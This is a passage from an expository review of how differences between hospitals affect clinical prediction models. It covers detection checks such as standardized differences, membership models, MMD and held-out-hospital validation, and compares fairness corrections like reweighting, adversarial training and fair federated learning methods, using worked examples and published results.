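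Patients care most about the chance that the model will catch their illness at the hospital they attend. A patient in group Y at the weaker of the two unequal hospitals has a 60% chance. That patient does not benefit from other patients there having the same chance, or from the other hospital's rate falling to match. Such patients gain most from a method that raises the lowest rates. Cui and colleagues' method comes close to this, because it first improves the model's performance at the hospital where it does worst, then improves it at the others only where performance does not get worse at any hospital.

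## How can skew between hospitals be detected?

Researchers can compare hospitals' records before training a model to see whether the patients differ. To find out whether those differences affect the model's performance, they have to test the finished model on each hospital's data separately. Even a large gap between its scores at two hospitals can come from their case mix rather than a fault in the model.

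Two invented hospitals, D and E, illustrate most of the checks. Each has 1,000 patients divided into three risk bands, and patients in the same band have the same risk of death at both hospitals.

| Risk of death | Patients at D | Deaths at D | Patients at E | Deaths at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 300 | 15 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 1,000 | 245 |

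### Comparing each site with the target population

The natural starting point is to compare each site's patients with those on whom doctors will use the model. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that this requires a good estimate of what the target population looks like. The *standardized mean difference* puts variables with different units, such as age and creatinine, on one scale:

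SMD = (mean at the site − mean in the target population) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the square root of the average of the two variances. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the mean is p, the share of patients who have it, and the variance is p(1 − p).

Suppose Northwestern wants to use a model trained at the University of Chicago. In Burkhart and colleagues' data, African American patients make up 55% of Chicago's patients and 12% of Northwestern's, a standardized difference of 1.02. Women make up 41% and 44%, a standardized difference of 0.06. Researchers commonly look more closely at anything above 0.1. A p-value would be less useful because, with 22,000 patients at one site and 65,756 at the other, even the three-point difference in the share of women is highly statistically significant.

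The SMD compares one variable at a time, so it misses differences in how variables combine. If half the patients at each of two hospitals are women and half are over 65, the SMDs for sex and for being over 65 are both zero, even if most of the older patients are women at one hospital and men at the other. The pathology guidance therefore also recommends looking for unexpected links between characteristics within a dataset. In a multi-hospital pool, this would include checking whether most of one group's records come from a single hospital, as they do for African American patients in the Chicago and Boston data.

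### Can a model tell which hospital a patient came from?

Researchers train a *membership model* to predict a patient's hospital from all the patient's characteristics together. Its AUROC measures how distinguishable the hospitals are. For hospitals D and E, a model given only the risk band reaches an AUROC of 0.71.

Lam, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving early prediction for adverse dengue outcomes*, used this check on 2,230 patients with dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, in eight countries in Asia and Latin America. They fitted one model to estimate each patient's probability of coming from each study site, then calculated an AUROC for each site against all the others. They also compared a single prediction model's risk estimates across sites. For each site with at least ten cases of moderate or severe dengue, they trained a simplified model on the other sites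 and tested it at that site.

Patients' characteristics and the rate of moderate or severe dengue differed notably between sites, but these differences had little effect on predictions, least of all on how well the model ranked patients. Hospitals can therefore share a model even when their data are distinguishable. The evidence for this is weaker in Latin America, where the study's main models performed worse and less consistently. Of the 380 patients there, 296 came from El Salvador, so the data provide little evidence about the other Latin American sites.

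Shen and colleagues' similarity score, also derived from a classifier that tells hospitals apart, explained only about 9% of the variation in how well models transferred between eICU hospitals. One reason may be that such a classifier can use drug codes or testing habits as easily as differences between patients. Fitting the membership model once with age, sex and diagnoses, and again with drug codes and test orders added, helps separate these sources. A large jump in AUROC suggests that much of the difference lies in record-keeping or care.

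### What a distribution test adds

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is a single number for how far apart two sets of patients are. It needs a rule for how similar two patients are, k, and compares the average similarity within each hospital with the average between them:

MMD² = average k within D + average k within E − 2 × average k between D and E

Under the simplest rule, two patients have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same risk band and 0 if not. Two random patients from D match 54% of the time, two from E match 34%, and one from each match 32%. MMD² is then 0.54 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.24. It would be zero if the two hospitals had the same mix. Real analyses use a rule that covers every variable, with similarity falling gradually as two records become less alike. To test whether the result could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the hospital labels many times and count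 how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

A significant result means only that the patients differ. The test does not identify which variables are responsible, and in large datasets it detects trivial differences. Even a large difference can predict lost performance poorly, as it did at the ten eICU hospitals that Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara studied. A test on patient characteristics also cannot detect concept shift. If patients in E's lowest band had a 10% risk of death instead of 5%, MMD² would still be 0.24.

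### The Johns Hopkins audit tool

G-AUDIT is a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA for finding hidden bias in datasets. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues described it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), and an earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two measures. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT in the summer of 2026.

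*Utility* measures how much knowing an attribute, such as a patient's sex or the type of scanner, reduces uncertainty about the outcome. *Detectability* measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the data. If both are high, a model can use the attribute as a shortcut. When the attribute is the hospital, detectability is close to what a membership model measures, and utility shows whether recognizing the hospital would help to predict the outcome. At hospitals D and E, where death rates are 12.5% and 24.5%, knowing the hospital removes about 2.5% of the uncertainty about who dies.

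Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In 25,331 skin images, the image's original height and width and the year of collection scored highest on detectability and utility combined, probably because they reflect the camera or clinic. Skin color was moderately detectable but had no utility. In doctors' notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. Among 34,386 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values.

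Utility and detectability scores are hard to translate into harm, so the researchers ran a worst-case experiment. They added an artificial marker that was linked to the outcome in training, then reversed the link in the test data. At the levels of utility found in the real attributes, AUROC fell by as much as about 0.2. This drop is an upper limit, since the reversal is equivalent to the hospitals with the highest death rates suddenly having the lowest.

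The method also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor. Ventilator use was highly detectable in the intensive care data, but it is a real sign of severe illness, so clinicians have to judge each flagged attribute. G-AUDIT could be applied to differences between hospitals, but none of the three tests used the hospital as the attribute, and its usefulness for that purpose in patient records is untested.

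### Testing on hospitals left out of training

In *held-out-hospital validation*, which statisticians also call internal-external cross-validation, researchers train the model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Every hospital then has a score from a model trained without its records.

Testing a model on held-out centers can give much worse results than ordinary tests. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model that looks for medication mismatches in 328 dialysis patients at four centers. Its AUROC was 0.701 after a standard correction for testing on the training patients, but 0.601 when each center was held out. At individual centers it ranged from 0.462, worse than guessing, to 0.789.

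Other models perform similarly across hospitals, but the hospitals may be too alike to make this a hard test. Das, Kundu and Tanny (2026), in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, predicted death in 1,782 patients at four hospitals, with held-out AUROCs from 0.722 to 0.777. With about 190 deaths per hospital, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024, so chance alone would explain this spread. But the four hospitals had nearly identical death rates, between 42.7% and 43.6%, so the study shows little about how the model would perform at a different kind of hospital.

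Hospitals in one study also often share a city or a health system. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients*, tested their pelvic fracture model on later patients at the four hospitals that supplied its training data, and on patients at a fifth hospital. They also rotated which hospital was held out. All five hospitals are in Wuhan, and the researchers caution that these tests do not replace an independent test elsewhere.

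### Reporting the spread as well as the average

An average over hospitals can hide a hospital where the model fails, and a simple range exaggerates the differences, because small hospitals give noisy results. A *random-effects* summary separates the two sources of variation:

observed score at hospital h = μ + real deviation of hospital h + chance error at hospital h

Here μ is the average over hospitals, and τ is the standard deviation of the hospitals' real deviations from μ. Researchers estimate both and often also report I², the share of the variation in observed scores that chance doesn't explain.

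A model's performance can be consistent across hospitals on one measure but not on another. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports an average AUROC of 0.82 with an I² of 0%, so the model ranked patients about equally well at every hospital. But I² was 83% for a measure of whether predicted risks were too high or too low overall. Most of that variation came from Groningen, which had few patients, so it may mean little.

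The most useful output for a hospital considering a model is the *prediction interval*, the range in which the score at a new hospital would probably fall. The AUROCs of Epic's first sepsis model at the nine hospitals in the earlier table average 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.71. Their standard deviation is 0.07, and chance explains little of this variation because even the smallest hospital had about 34,000 admissions. The prediction interval for a tenth similar hospital runs from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the model might be useless there or fairly good. The confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in the average.

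*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* provides a checklist known as TRIPOD-Cluster. Under it, researchers testing a model should compare their patients with those in the training data. They should also report the model's performance overall and at each site, with uncertainty intervals, and how much performance varied between sites. Collins and colleagues drew on TRIPOD-Cluster for the 27-item TRIPOD+AI checklist, which replaces the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Studies that ignore clustering should therefore use TRIPOD+AI, although TRIPOD-Cluster still refers them to the 2015 version.

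These guidelines cover reporting, and a study can follow them without testing its model at a dissimilar hospital. TRIPOD-Cluster lets researchers choose their own methods, though it generally recommends ones that account for differences between sites.

### Case mix or model failure?

Suppose that a model gives every patient at D and E the right risk, and that staff flag patients whose risk is 20% or more. At D, the model misses the 35 deaths in the lowest band, out of 125 deaths in total, a false negative rate of 28%. At E, it misses 15 of 245, or 6%. Staff flag 24% of survivors at D and 62% at E. The AUROC is nearly the same, at 0.77 for D and 0.76 for E.

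The difference in false negative rates comes from case mix alone, though a reviewer who saw only those rates might conclude that the model fails at D. D has many low-risk patients, and although few of them die, they account for more than a quarter of the deaths. Likewise, if one patient group has more low-risk patients than another, a perfect model will miss a larger share of that group's deaths, and a study using equalized odds will report a gap.

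In 2010, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They calculate the score the model would get at the new hospital if its predicted risks there were correct. This *benchmark* doesn't require outcome data. For E, the predicted risks add up to 245 expected deaths, 15 of them among patients below the threshold, so the benchmark false negative rate is 6%. If the observed rate is also about 6%, there is no sign that the model is failing, and the gap from D is due to case mix.

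If patients in E's lowest band really have a 10% risk of death, 30 of them die, and the model misses 30 of 260 deaths, or 11.5%. That is far below D's 28% but nearly double the benchmark. Comparing the hospitals directly would have suggested that the model works best at E, the one hospital where it underestimates risk.

The benchmark depends on the predictions it is meant to check. If those predictions are too extreme, for example, the benchmark AUROC will be higher than any model could achieve with the same predictors. Vergouwe and colleagues therefore also refit the model on the new hospital's patients to see how well a model can perform there with the same predictors.

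*Reweighting* avoids that assumption by using real outcomes. Researchers weight D's patients so that D's patient mix matches E's. Patients in the lowest band get a weight of 300/700, or 0.43, and those in the other bands get 2 and 3. The weighted false negative rate at D is 6%, which is the rate to expect at E if patients with the same records have the same risk at both hospitals. When there are many variables, researchers calculate the weights from a membership model.

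Reweighting reduces precision, because D's 1,000 weighted patients are only as informative as about 547 equally weighted ones. It also fails if E admits kinds of patients that D never admits.

The first step in a 2015 framework by Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, which TRIPOD-Cluster cites, is to measure how similar the two hospitals' patients are. If the patients are nearly the same, a good score shows that the results are reproducible, but the patients must differ for it to show that the model transfers.

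### Dividing a change in performance among its causes

Newer tools try to calculate how much each cause contributes, but the result can depend on which cause is changed first. In the example where E's low-risk patients have a higher risk than predicted, the false negative rate goes from 28% at D to 11.5% at E. Changing the case mix first lowers the rate from 28% to 6%, and the higher risk then adds about 5 points. Changing the risk first raises the rate from 28% to 44%, so the higher risk adds about 16 points, and the case mix then subtracts 32. Both calculations are correct, but they attribute very different amounts of the change to the model.

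*"Why did the Model Fail?"* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) averages over all the possible orders, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. For E, this rule attributes an increase of about 11 points to the higher risk and a decrease of about 27 to case mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares the model's errors among kinds of patient found at both hospitals, and separates out the effect of patients who are rare or absent in the training data.

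These methods show which part of the data changed, but not why. The higher risk at E could come from worse care, different coding or a factor missing from the record. In some of the 467 studies covered by *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, researchers tried to explain the biases they found, but most of the causes remained unclear, largely because they had not analyzed the context enough. Finding the cause usually requires someone who knows the hospital.

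### What twenty deaths can show

All of these checks become unreliable when a group is small. If a hospital has 20 deaths among its Black patients and a model fails to predict five of them, the false negative rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. Even if the model misses none of the 20, the true rate could be as high as 17%. With 200 deaths and 50 missed, the interval narrows to about 19% to 32%.

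A hospital needs about 290 deaths in a patient group to measure a rate near 25% among those deaths to within 5 points. To measure a gap between two groups that precisely, it needs about 580 deaths in each, or 5,800 patients per group at a death rate of 10%. The average hospital in eICU has about 36 Hispanic stays. A whole hospital can also have too few cases. *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features* advises caution about the AUROC at one held-out hospital, where only seven of 54 patients had the disease.

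Testing many small groups also creates false alarms. An audit that compares five groups with the majority at 49 hospitals makes 245 comparisons, and about 12 of them would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the model were perfectly fair.

*Partial pooling* reduces both problems by moving each hospital's estimate toward the average, and moving it further when the hospital has less data. Suppose the false negative rate averages 25% and true rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. A hospital where the model missed 9 of 20 deaths (45%) then gets an estimate of about 29%. That is a better guess on average, but it would also hide a hospital whose true rate is 45%. A sensible response is to collect more data there, for example from earlier years, before concluding that the model is unfair or that it is safe.

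### Auditing a federation with counts only

Hospitals in a federation can run most of these checks, like the earlier check of false negative rates, by sharing only totals.

| Check | What each hospital sends |
|---|---|
| Standardized mean difference | Number of patients, and the sum and sum of squares of each variable |
| False negative rate by group | Deaths and missed deaths in each group |
| Benchmark for that rate | Sum of predicted risks above and below the threshold |
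| AUROC and calibration | Deaths and survivors in each band of predicted risk |
| MMD between hospitals | Share of patients in each category, or averages of agreed summary values |

The server should use these totals to calculate the AUROC for each hospital, then summarize the results with random effects. It should do the same for gaps between patient groups. Adding D's and E's counts together gives an AUROC of 0.78, higher than at either hospital, because the combined figure also includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Those pairs, such as someone who died at E and someone who survived at D, are easier to rank because E's patients are sicker.

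Two checks are harder to run in a federation. For a membership model, each client would have records from only one hospital, so all of its training examples would have the same label, an extreme version of the differences that cause client drift. Held-out-hospital validation is possible, but it requires an additional training run for each hospital left out, or 49 runs for a federation of 49 hospitals.

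Privacy rules also make small groups harder to find. Many health agencies won't publish a count below about ten, because it might identify someone. In Tertulino and colleagues' test sets, which had less than one death among Asian patients per hospital, that rule would hide nearly every hospital's count for the group. Secure aggregation would still give the overall rate, but not each hospital's rate.

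### How often researchers look

Many studies never test a model outside the hospitals whose data trained it. Of 29 studies in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, 14 included an external test. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies of sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that only 15 tested their main model on later patients, at another center or through independent investigators. Only nine explicitly analyzed calibration.

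The hospital gets even less attention in fairness studies. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024 and recorded how each grouped its patients. Sex was used in 67% of the studies, race or ethnicity in 64% and age in 36%. Only four studies (5%) used system or institutional factors. Two of these used the hospital's location, such as whether it was in a high-income or low-income country, and the other two used properties of the scanner.

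The 5% figure probably understates how often researchers compare hospitals, because Mahamadou and colleagues searched one database for papers containing the phrase "bias mitigation". Studies that test a model at several hospitals often call this validation and never mention bias. The figure is better evidence that bias mitigation and multi-hospital testing are rarely combined, so most fairness studies can't separate differences between patient groups from differences between hospitals.

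## Which corrections during training work?

Developers can correct for uneven data during training by giving some records or hospitals more weight, or by penalizing differences between groups. In most experiments, this narrowed the measured gaps but reduced accuracy slightly. However, some of the gains depend on only a few patients, many of the hospitals are artificial, and elaborate methods did not clearly outperform simple ones.

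### Reweighting

The simplest correction multiplies each record's error by a weight. To make a group count as much in training as it does in the target population,

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the training data

The pool of hospitals A, B and C is 35% women. If the target population is half women, each woman's record gets a weight of 0.50/0.35 = 1.43 and each man's gets 0.50/0.65 = 0.77. Unequal weights reduce precision, and the *effective sample size* measures by how much:

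effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Balancing the sexes reduces the effective sample from 100,000 records to about 91,000. Weighting the three hospitals equally reduces it to about 32,000, because each record from C then counts 16 times as much as one from A. The weighted pool would be 50% women either way, but with equal hospital weights the 3,500 women at C would carry 47% of the weight given to women, so a few unusual patients there could change the model.

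Weighting records to balance the sexes adds no information about women, and 69% of the women's records still come from A. In the earlier example, where a blood result means a 10% risk for men and 20% for women, balanced weights raise the prediction from a model that omits sex from about 13.5% to 15%. The prediction moves closer to the true risk for women and further from it for men. Adding sex as a predictor gives both groups the right risk without weights. Weights are most useful when a model cannot fit every kind of patient and developers want it to fit the target population best.

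### FedWeight

FedWeight, which Zhu, Bai and colleagues published in 2025, lets hospitals in a federation reweight their patients by exchanging summaries instead of records. As *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* describes the method, each hospital first fits a *density estimator*, a statistical model of how common each kind of patient is in its records. The target hospital sends its estimator to the other hospitals, which use it to calculate a weight for each of their own patients and apply the weights during local training. The usual weight for this purpose is

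weight of patient x = density of x at the target hospital / density of x at the patient's own hospital

If C is the target and the weights adjust only for sex, women at A get a weight of 2.33 and men 0.43, which reduces the effective sample size of A's 80,000 records to about 45,000. Matching on dozens of variables would usually reduce it much further. C would also have to fit its weight estimator with only 5,000 patients of its own, so the hospitals that most need outside data will have the least reliable weights.

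FedWeight, like any reweighting by patient characteristics, corrects only covariate shift. This may be why reweighting helped so little in the study of psychiatric readmissions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove the hospital's influence from a model's predictions. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, used it to train a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 from vital signs and routine blood tests. The data came from four English NHS trusts (public hospital organizations) in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. Oxford supplied 74% of the 150,304 training records and Bedfordshire 0.6%.

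The method trains two neural networks against each other. A *predictor* estimates the chance that a patient is infected. An *adversary* receives that estimate and the patient's true status, and tries to guess the hospital. If it succeeds, patients with the same true status are getting different estimates at different hospitals, which is what equalized odds forbids when the hospital is the protected attribute. The predictor therefore minimizes

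L = L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

where L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's error and α sets the importance of fairness. The last term rewards the predictor when the adversary guesses badly. The middle term steers the early stages of training and fades as the predictor improves.

Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the standard deviation of error rates across the four trusts, so zero means the rates are equal. Adversarial training reduced it slightly, from 0.020 to 0.017 for detection rates and from 0.053 to 0.048 for false positive rates. AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.902. The test set held only about 29 infected patients from Bedfordshire, so one more missed case would lower that trust's detection rate by over three percentage points.

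### Rewards that depend on the hospital

In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from rewards for its decisions. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, applied it to the same screening problem. When the model classifies a patient correctly, it earns a reward that depends on the hospital m:

λ_m = (1/N_m) / √(1/N₁² + 1/N₂² + …)

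where N_m is the number of training patients from that hospital. At A, B and C the rewards would be 0.06, 0.32 and 0.95. A wrong answer costs an amount that the researchers calculate in the same way from the numbers of infected and uninfected patients. A training episode also ends when the model misses an infected patient, which cuts off further rewards.

This is close to weighting records by the inverse of hospital size. The researchers argue that it works better because ordinary training adds up errors over a batch of patients, so the majority dominates. They tested the idea on 14,585 records from the four trusts, setting each model's threshold to catch about 90% of infections.

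| Model | Spread of detection rates | Spread of false positive rates | AUROC | Uninfected patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.879 | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.882 | 64% |
| Neural network | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.891 | 68% |
| Neural network, weighted by hospital | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.894 | 69% |
| Boosted trees | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.900 | 72% |
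| Boosted trees, weighted by hospital | 0.014 | 0.057 | 0.901 | 68% |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest spreads, but its AUROC was 0.012 below the ordinary neural network's and 0.021 below the boosted trees'. Compared with boosted trees, it caught about 13 more infections but wrongly flagged about 1,300 more uninfected patients. Weighted boosted trees had detection rates almost as even as reinforcement learning's, caught about as many infections, and wrongly flagged about 800 fewer patients, but they had a wider spread in false positive rates.

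The team repeated the test in eICU, predicting discharge status with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The spread of detection rates was 0.032 for both reinforcement learning and a weighted neural network, and 0.033 for an ordinary network. The spread of false positive rates was 0.022 for reinforcement learning, against 0.033 and 0.037 for the two networks. Ordinary boosted trees also had a spread of 0.022, with a higher AUROC than reinforcement learning (0.875 against 0.829).

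Scores for ethnic groups can be very unstable. Both English studies tested an adversarial model on Bedfordshire patients, but the spread of detection rates across ethnic groups was 0.095 in the adversarial study and below 0.001 in the reinforcement-learning study, which left out patients whose recorded ethnicity was ambiguous. Bedfordshire had only 71 South Asian and 36 Black patients. If infection was as common in these groups as among all Bedfordshire patients, about nine of the South Asian patients and four of the Black patients had COVID-19.

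### Adding a hospital in Vietnam

In *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries* (2024), Yang, Clifton and colleagues added intensive care patients from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, which supplied 2.6% of the training data. Three quarters of its patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% at the English trusts.

| Model | Spread of detection rates | Spread of false positive rates | AUROC, all sites | AUROC, Vietnam |
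|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.086 | 0.264 | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Neural network | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.866 | 0.723 |
| Adversarial training | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.852 | 0.757 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.056 | 0.204 | 0.858 | 0.781 |
| Neural network without breathing rate | 0.052 | 0.196 | 0.839 | 0.694 |

Both corrections raised the neural network's AUROC in Vietnam, but boosted trees with no correction had the highest AUROC there, despite having the worst fairness scores. The network without breathing rate had the best fairness scores in the table but the lowest AUROC in Vietnam, so equalized odds would be a poor basis for choosing a model for a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City.

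In the test set from Vietnam, reinforcement learning correctly cleared about six more of the roughly 90 uninfected patients than the ordinary neural network did, but it missed about eight more of the roughly 275 infected ones. The detection rate there fell from 97% to 94%, closer to the lower rates in England. Some of the measured gain in fairness therefore came from missing more infections in Vietnam.

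### Are equal error rates the right aim?

Even when a model's error rates are equal across hospitals, its results mean different things where infection rates differ. Suppose a model detects 90% of COVID-19 infections and clears 60% of uninfected patients at every hospital, which satisfies equalized odds perfectly. Where 5% of patients are infected, about one in 115 of the patients it clears has COVID-19. Where 75% are infected, one in three does. A negative result would be safe to act on in England but not at the Vietnamese hospital.

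Forcing the rates to be equal can also make correct predictions worse. At hospitals D and E, a perfect model would have different false negative rates because of case mix alone, and an adversary could use the difference to guess a patient's hospital. Of the 50 deaths among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 35 are at D, so guessing D for these deaths would be right 70% of the time. Adversarial training would penalize the model for the adversary's correct guesses and push its predictions away from the true risks.

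Aiming for equal error rates makes more sense when hospitals differ in record-keeping or equipment rather than in their patients. Yang and colleagues suspect that busy staff in Vietnam counted breathing rates less carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and they note that the hospital's thermometers were not digital. Yet removing breathing rate, the most influential predictor, made the model worse there. A badly recorded measurement can still be useful, so developers cannot assume that a predictor is harmful because it differs between hospitals.

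For four trusts that screen similar emergency patients, equal rates may be a reasonable approximate goal. For an English emergency department and a Vietnamese intensive care unit, a more sensible goal is accurate risk predictions at each hospital, both overall and for each patient group.

### Giving more weight to the worst hospital

Under FedAvg, a small hospital can have a high error without affecting the total much. *Agnostic federated learning*, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh introduced in 2019, instead minimizes

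max over λ of [λ₁F₁(w) + λ₂F₂(w) + … + λ_K F_K(w)]

where F_k is the average error at hospital k and the λ's are weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the hospital with the highest error, so training reduces the worst hospital's error first. In the earlier lactate example, pooled training settles on a coefficient of 0.60. Minimizing the largest gap between a hospital's error and its own best gives 0.84, much closer to the 1.00 that suits C.

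*q-FFL*, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues proposed the same year, is a milder version. It minimizes

Σ (n_k/n) × F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q+1), summed over hospitals

In effect, this multiplies each hospital's usual influence by F_k^q. With q = 0 the objective is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the worst-hospital objective.

Both methods give more weight to hospitals with high error, whether the model fits badly there or the patients' outcomes are harder to predict. With the standard measure of error for probabilities (log loss), a perfect model scores 0.31 at D and 0.47 at E, because more of E's patients have risks near 50%. Even with that model, agnostic federated learning would concentrate on E, where nothing is left to improve, and q-FFL with q = 1 would give each record from E about 1.5 times the influence of one from D.

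Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, propose a compromise called FedUFO. It uses the same objective as agnostic federated learning but keeps the group weights λ within a distance ρ of equal. With ρ = 0 the weights stay equal, and with no limit only the group with the highest error counts. After each round, the server raises the weights of groups with higher errors. The groups can be hospitals, kinds of patient or both, so FedUFO can target either type of gap.

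### Weighting hospitals by how fair their models are

FairFed (2021) changes how the server averages the hospitals' models. It starts from FedAvg's weights and then shifts weight toward hospitals whose fairness score F_k is closer to the score F for all hospitals together.

Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023), in *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, reward low unfairness instead. Here F_k is the unfairness of hospital k's model, such as the standard deviation of its detection rates across racial groups. After each round,

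new weight of k = old weight of k + β × (highest F of any hospital − F_k)

and the server rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With β = 0 this is FedAvg.

Because the adjustments accumulate, this rule can overturn the original weights. Suppose A, B and C have unfairness scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 in every round, and β is 1. After ten rounds, their weights change from 80%, 15% and 5% to about 44%, 55% and 0.5%. C has almost no influence, although its high score may just reflect a small number of deaths. A hospital that treats many racial groups could also lose influence to one that treats mostly one group, where a gap has little chance to appear. In practice, scores change from round to round, which would weaken this effect.

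Poulain and colleagues divided patients in MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, among five artificial clients with uneven racial mixes, then predicted deaths. The spread of detection rates across racial groups was 0.049 with FedAvg, 0.034 with FairFed and 0.033 with their new method. Accuracy was 77.1%, 76.5% and 76.4%, respectively. FairFed and the new method were indistinguishable, since results varied by about 0.014 between test runs. Every client also used adversarial training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the averaging rule. Models trained separately at each client had a spread of 0.110, so most of the improvement came from federation.

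When the researchers divided patients among clients at random, raising β from 0 to 2.5 reduced the spread from 0.051 to 0.030 and accuracy from 76.6% to 76.2%. At β = 5, both fairness and accuracy got worse, probably because the weights changed too much between rounds. The researchers did not measure how the method affected performance at each client.

### Comparing the federated methods

Zhang and colleagues tested all these methods on small public datasets split among simulated hospitals. The table covers SUPPORT, with 1,000 seriously ill hospitalized adults, and a set of 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across hospitals.

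| Method | SUPPORT: spread | Worst hospital | Overall | COVID-19: spread | Worst hospital | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.103 | 54.3% | 65.6% | 0.031 | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 0.025 | 62.9% | 65.6% | 0.012 | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| q-FFL | 0.012 | 64.0% | 64.4% | 0.019 | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| FairFed | 0.091 | 54.3% | 64.4% | 0.014 | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| Poulain and colleagues | 0.034 | 60.0% | 63.8% | 0.011 | 62.0% | 62.6% |
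| FedUFO | 0.007 | 64.8% | 65.0% | 0.001 | 64.1% | 64.2% |

The SUPPORT figures come from a tiny test set, so they are less impressive than they look. The percentages match 35 test patients at the smaller hospital and 125 at the larger one. With those numbers, FedAvg predicted correctly for 19 of the 35 and 86 of the 125, and FedUFO for 23 and 81. FedUFO therefore closed a gap of 14.5 percentage points between the hospitals by getting four more predictions right at the smaller one and five fewer at the larger one.

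On the COVID-19 data, all five methods narrowed the spread in accuracy across hospitals, but only FedUFO raised accuracy at the worst-performing hospital. The other four lowered it there by 0.7 to 1.3 points, so the spread alone doesn't show whether a method helped that hospital.

Methods that aimed only at equality between hospitals did not help the worst-off racial group. In a separate test on the COVID-19 data, they narrowed the gap in detection rates between racial groups somewhat, from 0.318 with FedAvg to 0.267 with agnostic federated learning and 0.299 with q-FFL. But the worst-off group's detection rate fell from 36% with FedAvg to 29% with agnostic federated learning and 19% with q-FFL. It was higher with methods that targeted racial gaps directly, at 50% for FairFed, 47% for Poulain and colleagues' method and 62% for FedUFO. FedUFO's overall accuracy was 61.5%, against 62.3% for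 FedAvg. The team that designed FedUFO ran these tests, and independent tests on real hospitals could find a smaller advantage.

### A penalty for unequal scores

*FairFML* leaves the averaging alone and changes what each hospital minimizes:

L(w) + λ × [average of (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)]² + γ‖w‖²

L is the ordinary error, and w·x is a patient's score before the model converts it to a probability. The average is over pairs of a woman i and a man j, and a pair counts only if both had the same outcome. The penalty is zero when women and men with the same outcome have the same average score. The last term keeps the coefficients small. The paper's formula lacks the square, presumably by mistake, since without it the model could lower its loss indefinitely by lowering women's scores.

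λ is chosen by raising it at each hospital until accuracy falls below a set limit, such as 99.5% of its original value. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates, because two groups can have the same average but different shares of scores above the alarm threshold.

The researchers tested FairFML on 7,425 cardiac arrests from a North American registry, predicting which patients would leave hospital with good brain function. They simulated four or six sites by dividing patients by race or age. Compared with a pooled model, FairFML improved measures of fairness between women and men by up to 65%, and its AUROC was less than 0.02 lower. But the pooled model had no fairness penalty, so the comparison does not show how much a pooled model would have improved with one. With about 2,200 test patients, of whom roughly 10% had a good outcome, each of six sites would have had about 40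 good outcomes among women and men combined.

### A result that did not hold up

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An rebuilt their own correction method from raw public data in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (August 2026). The method weights patients so that their racial mix is closer to that of a reference population, limits extreme weights, and adds inputs that record which values are missing. They compared it with an ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, at predicting readmission within 30 days. The new analysis did not reproduce an earlier version's claim that the method improved both accuracy and fairness.

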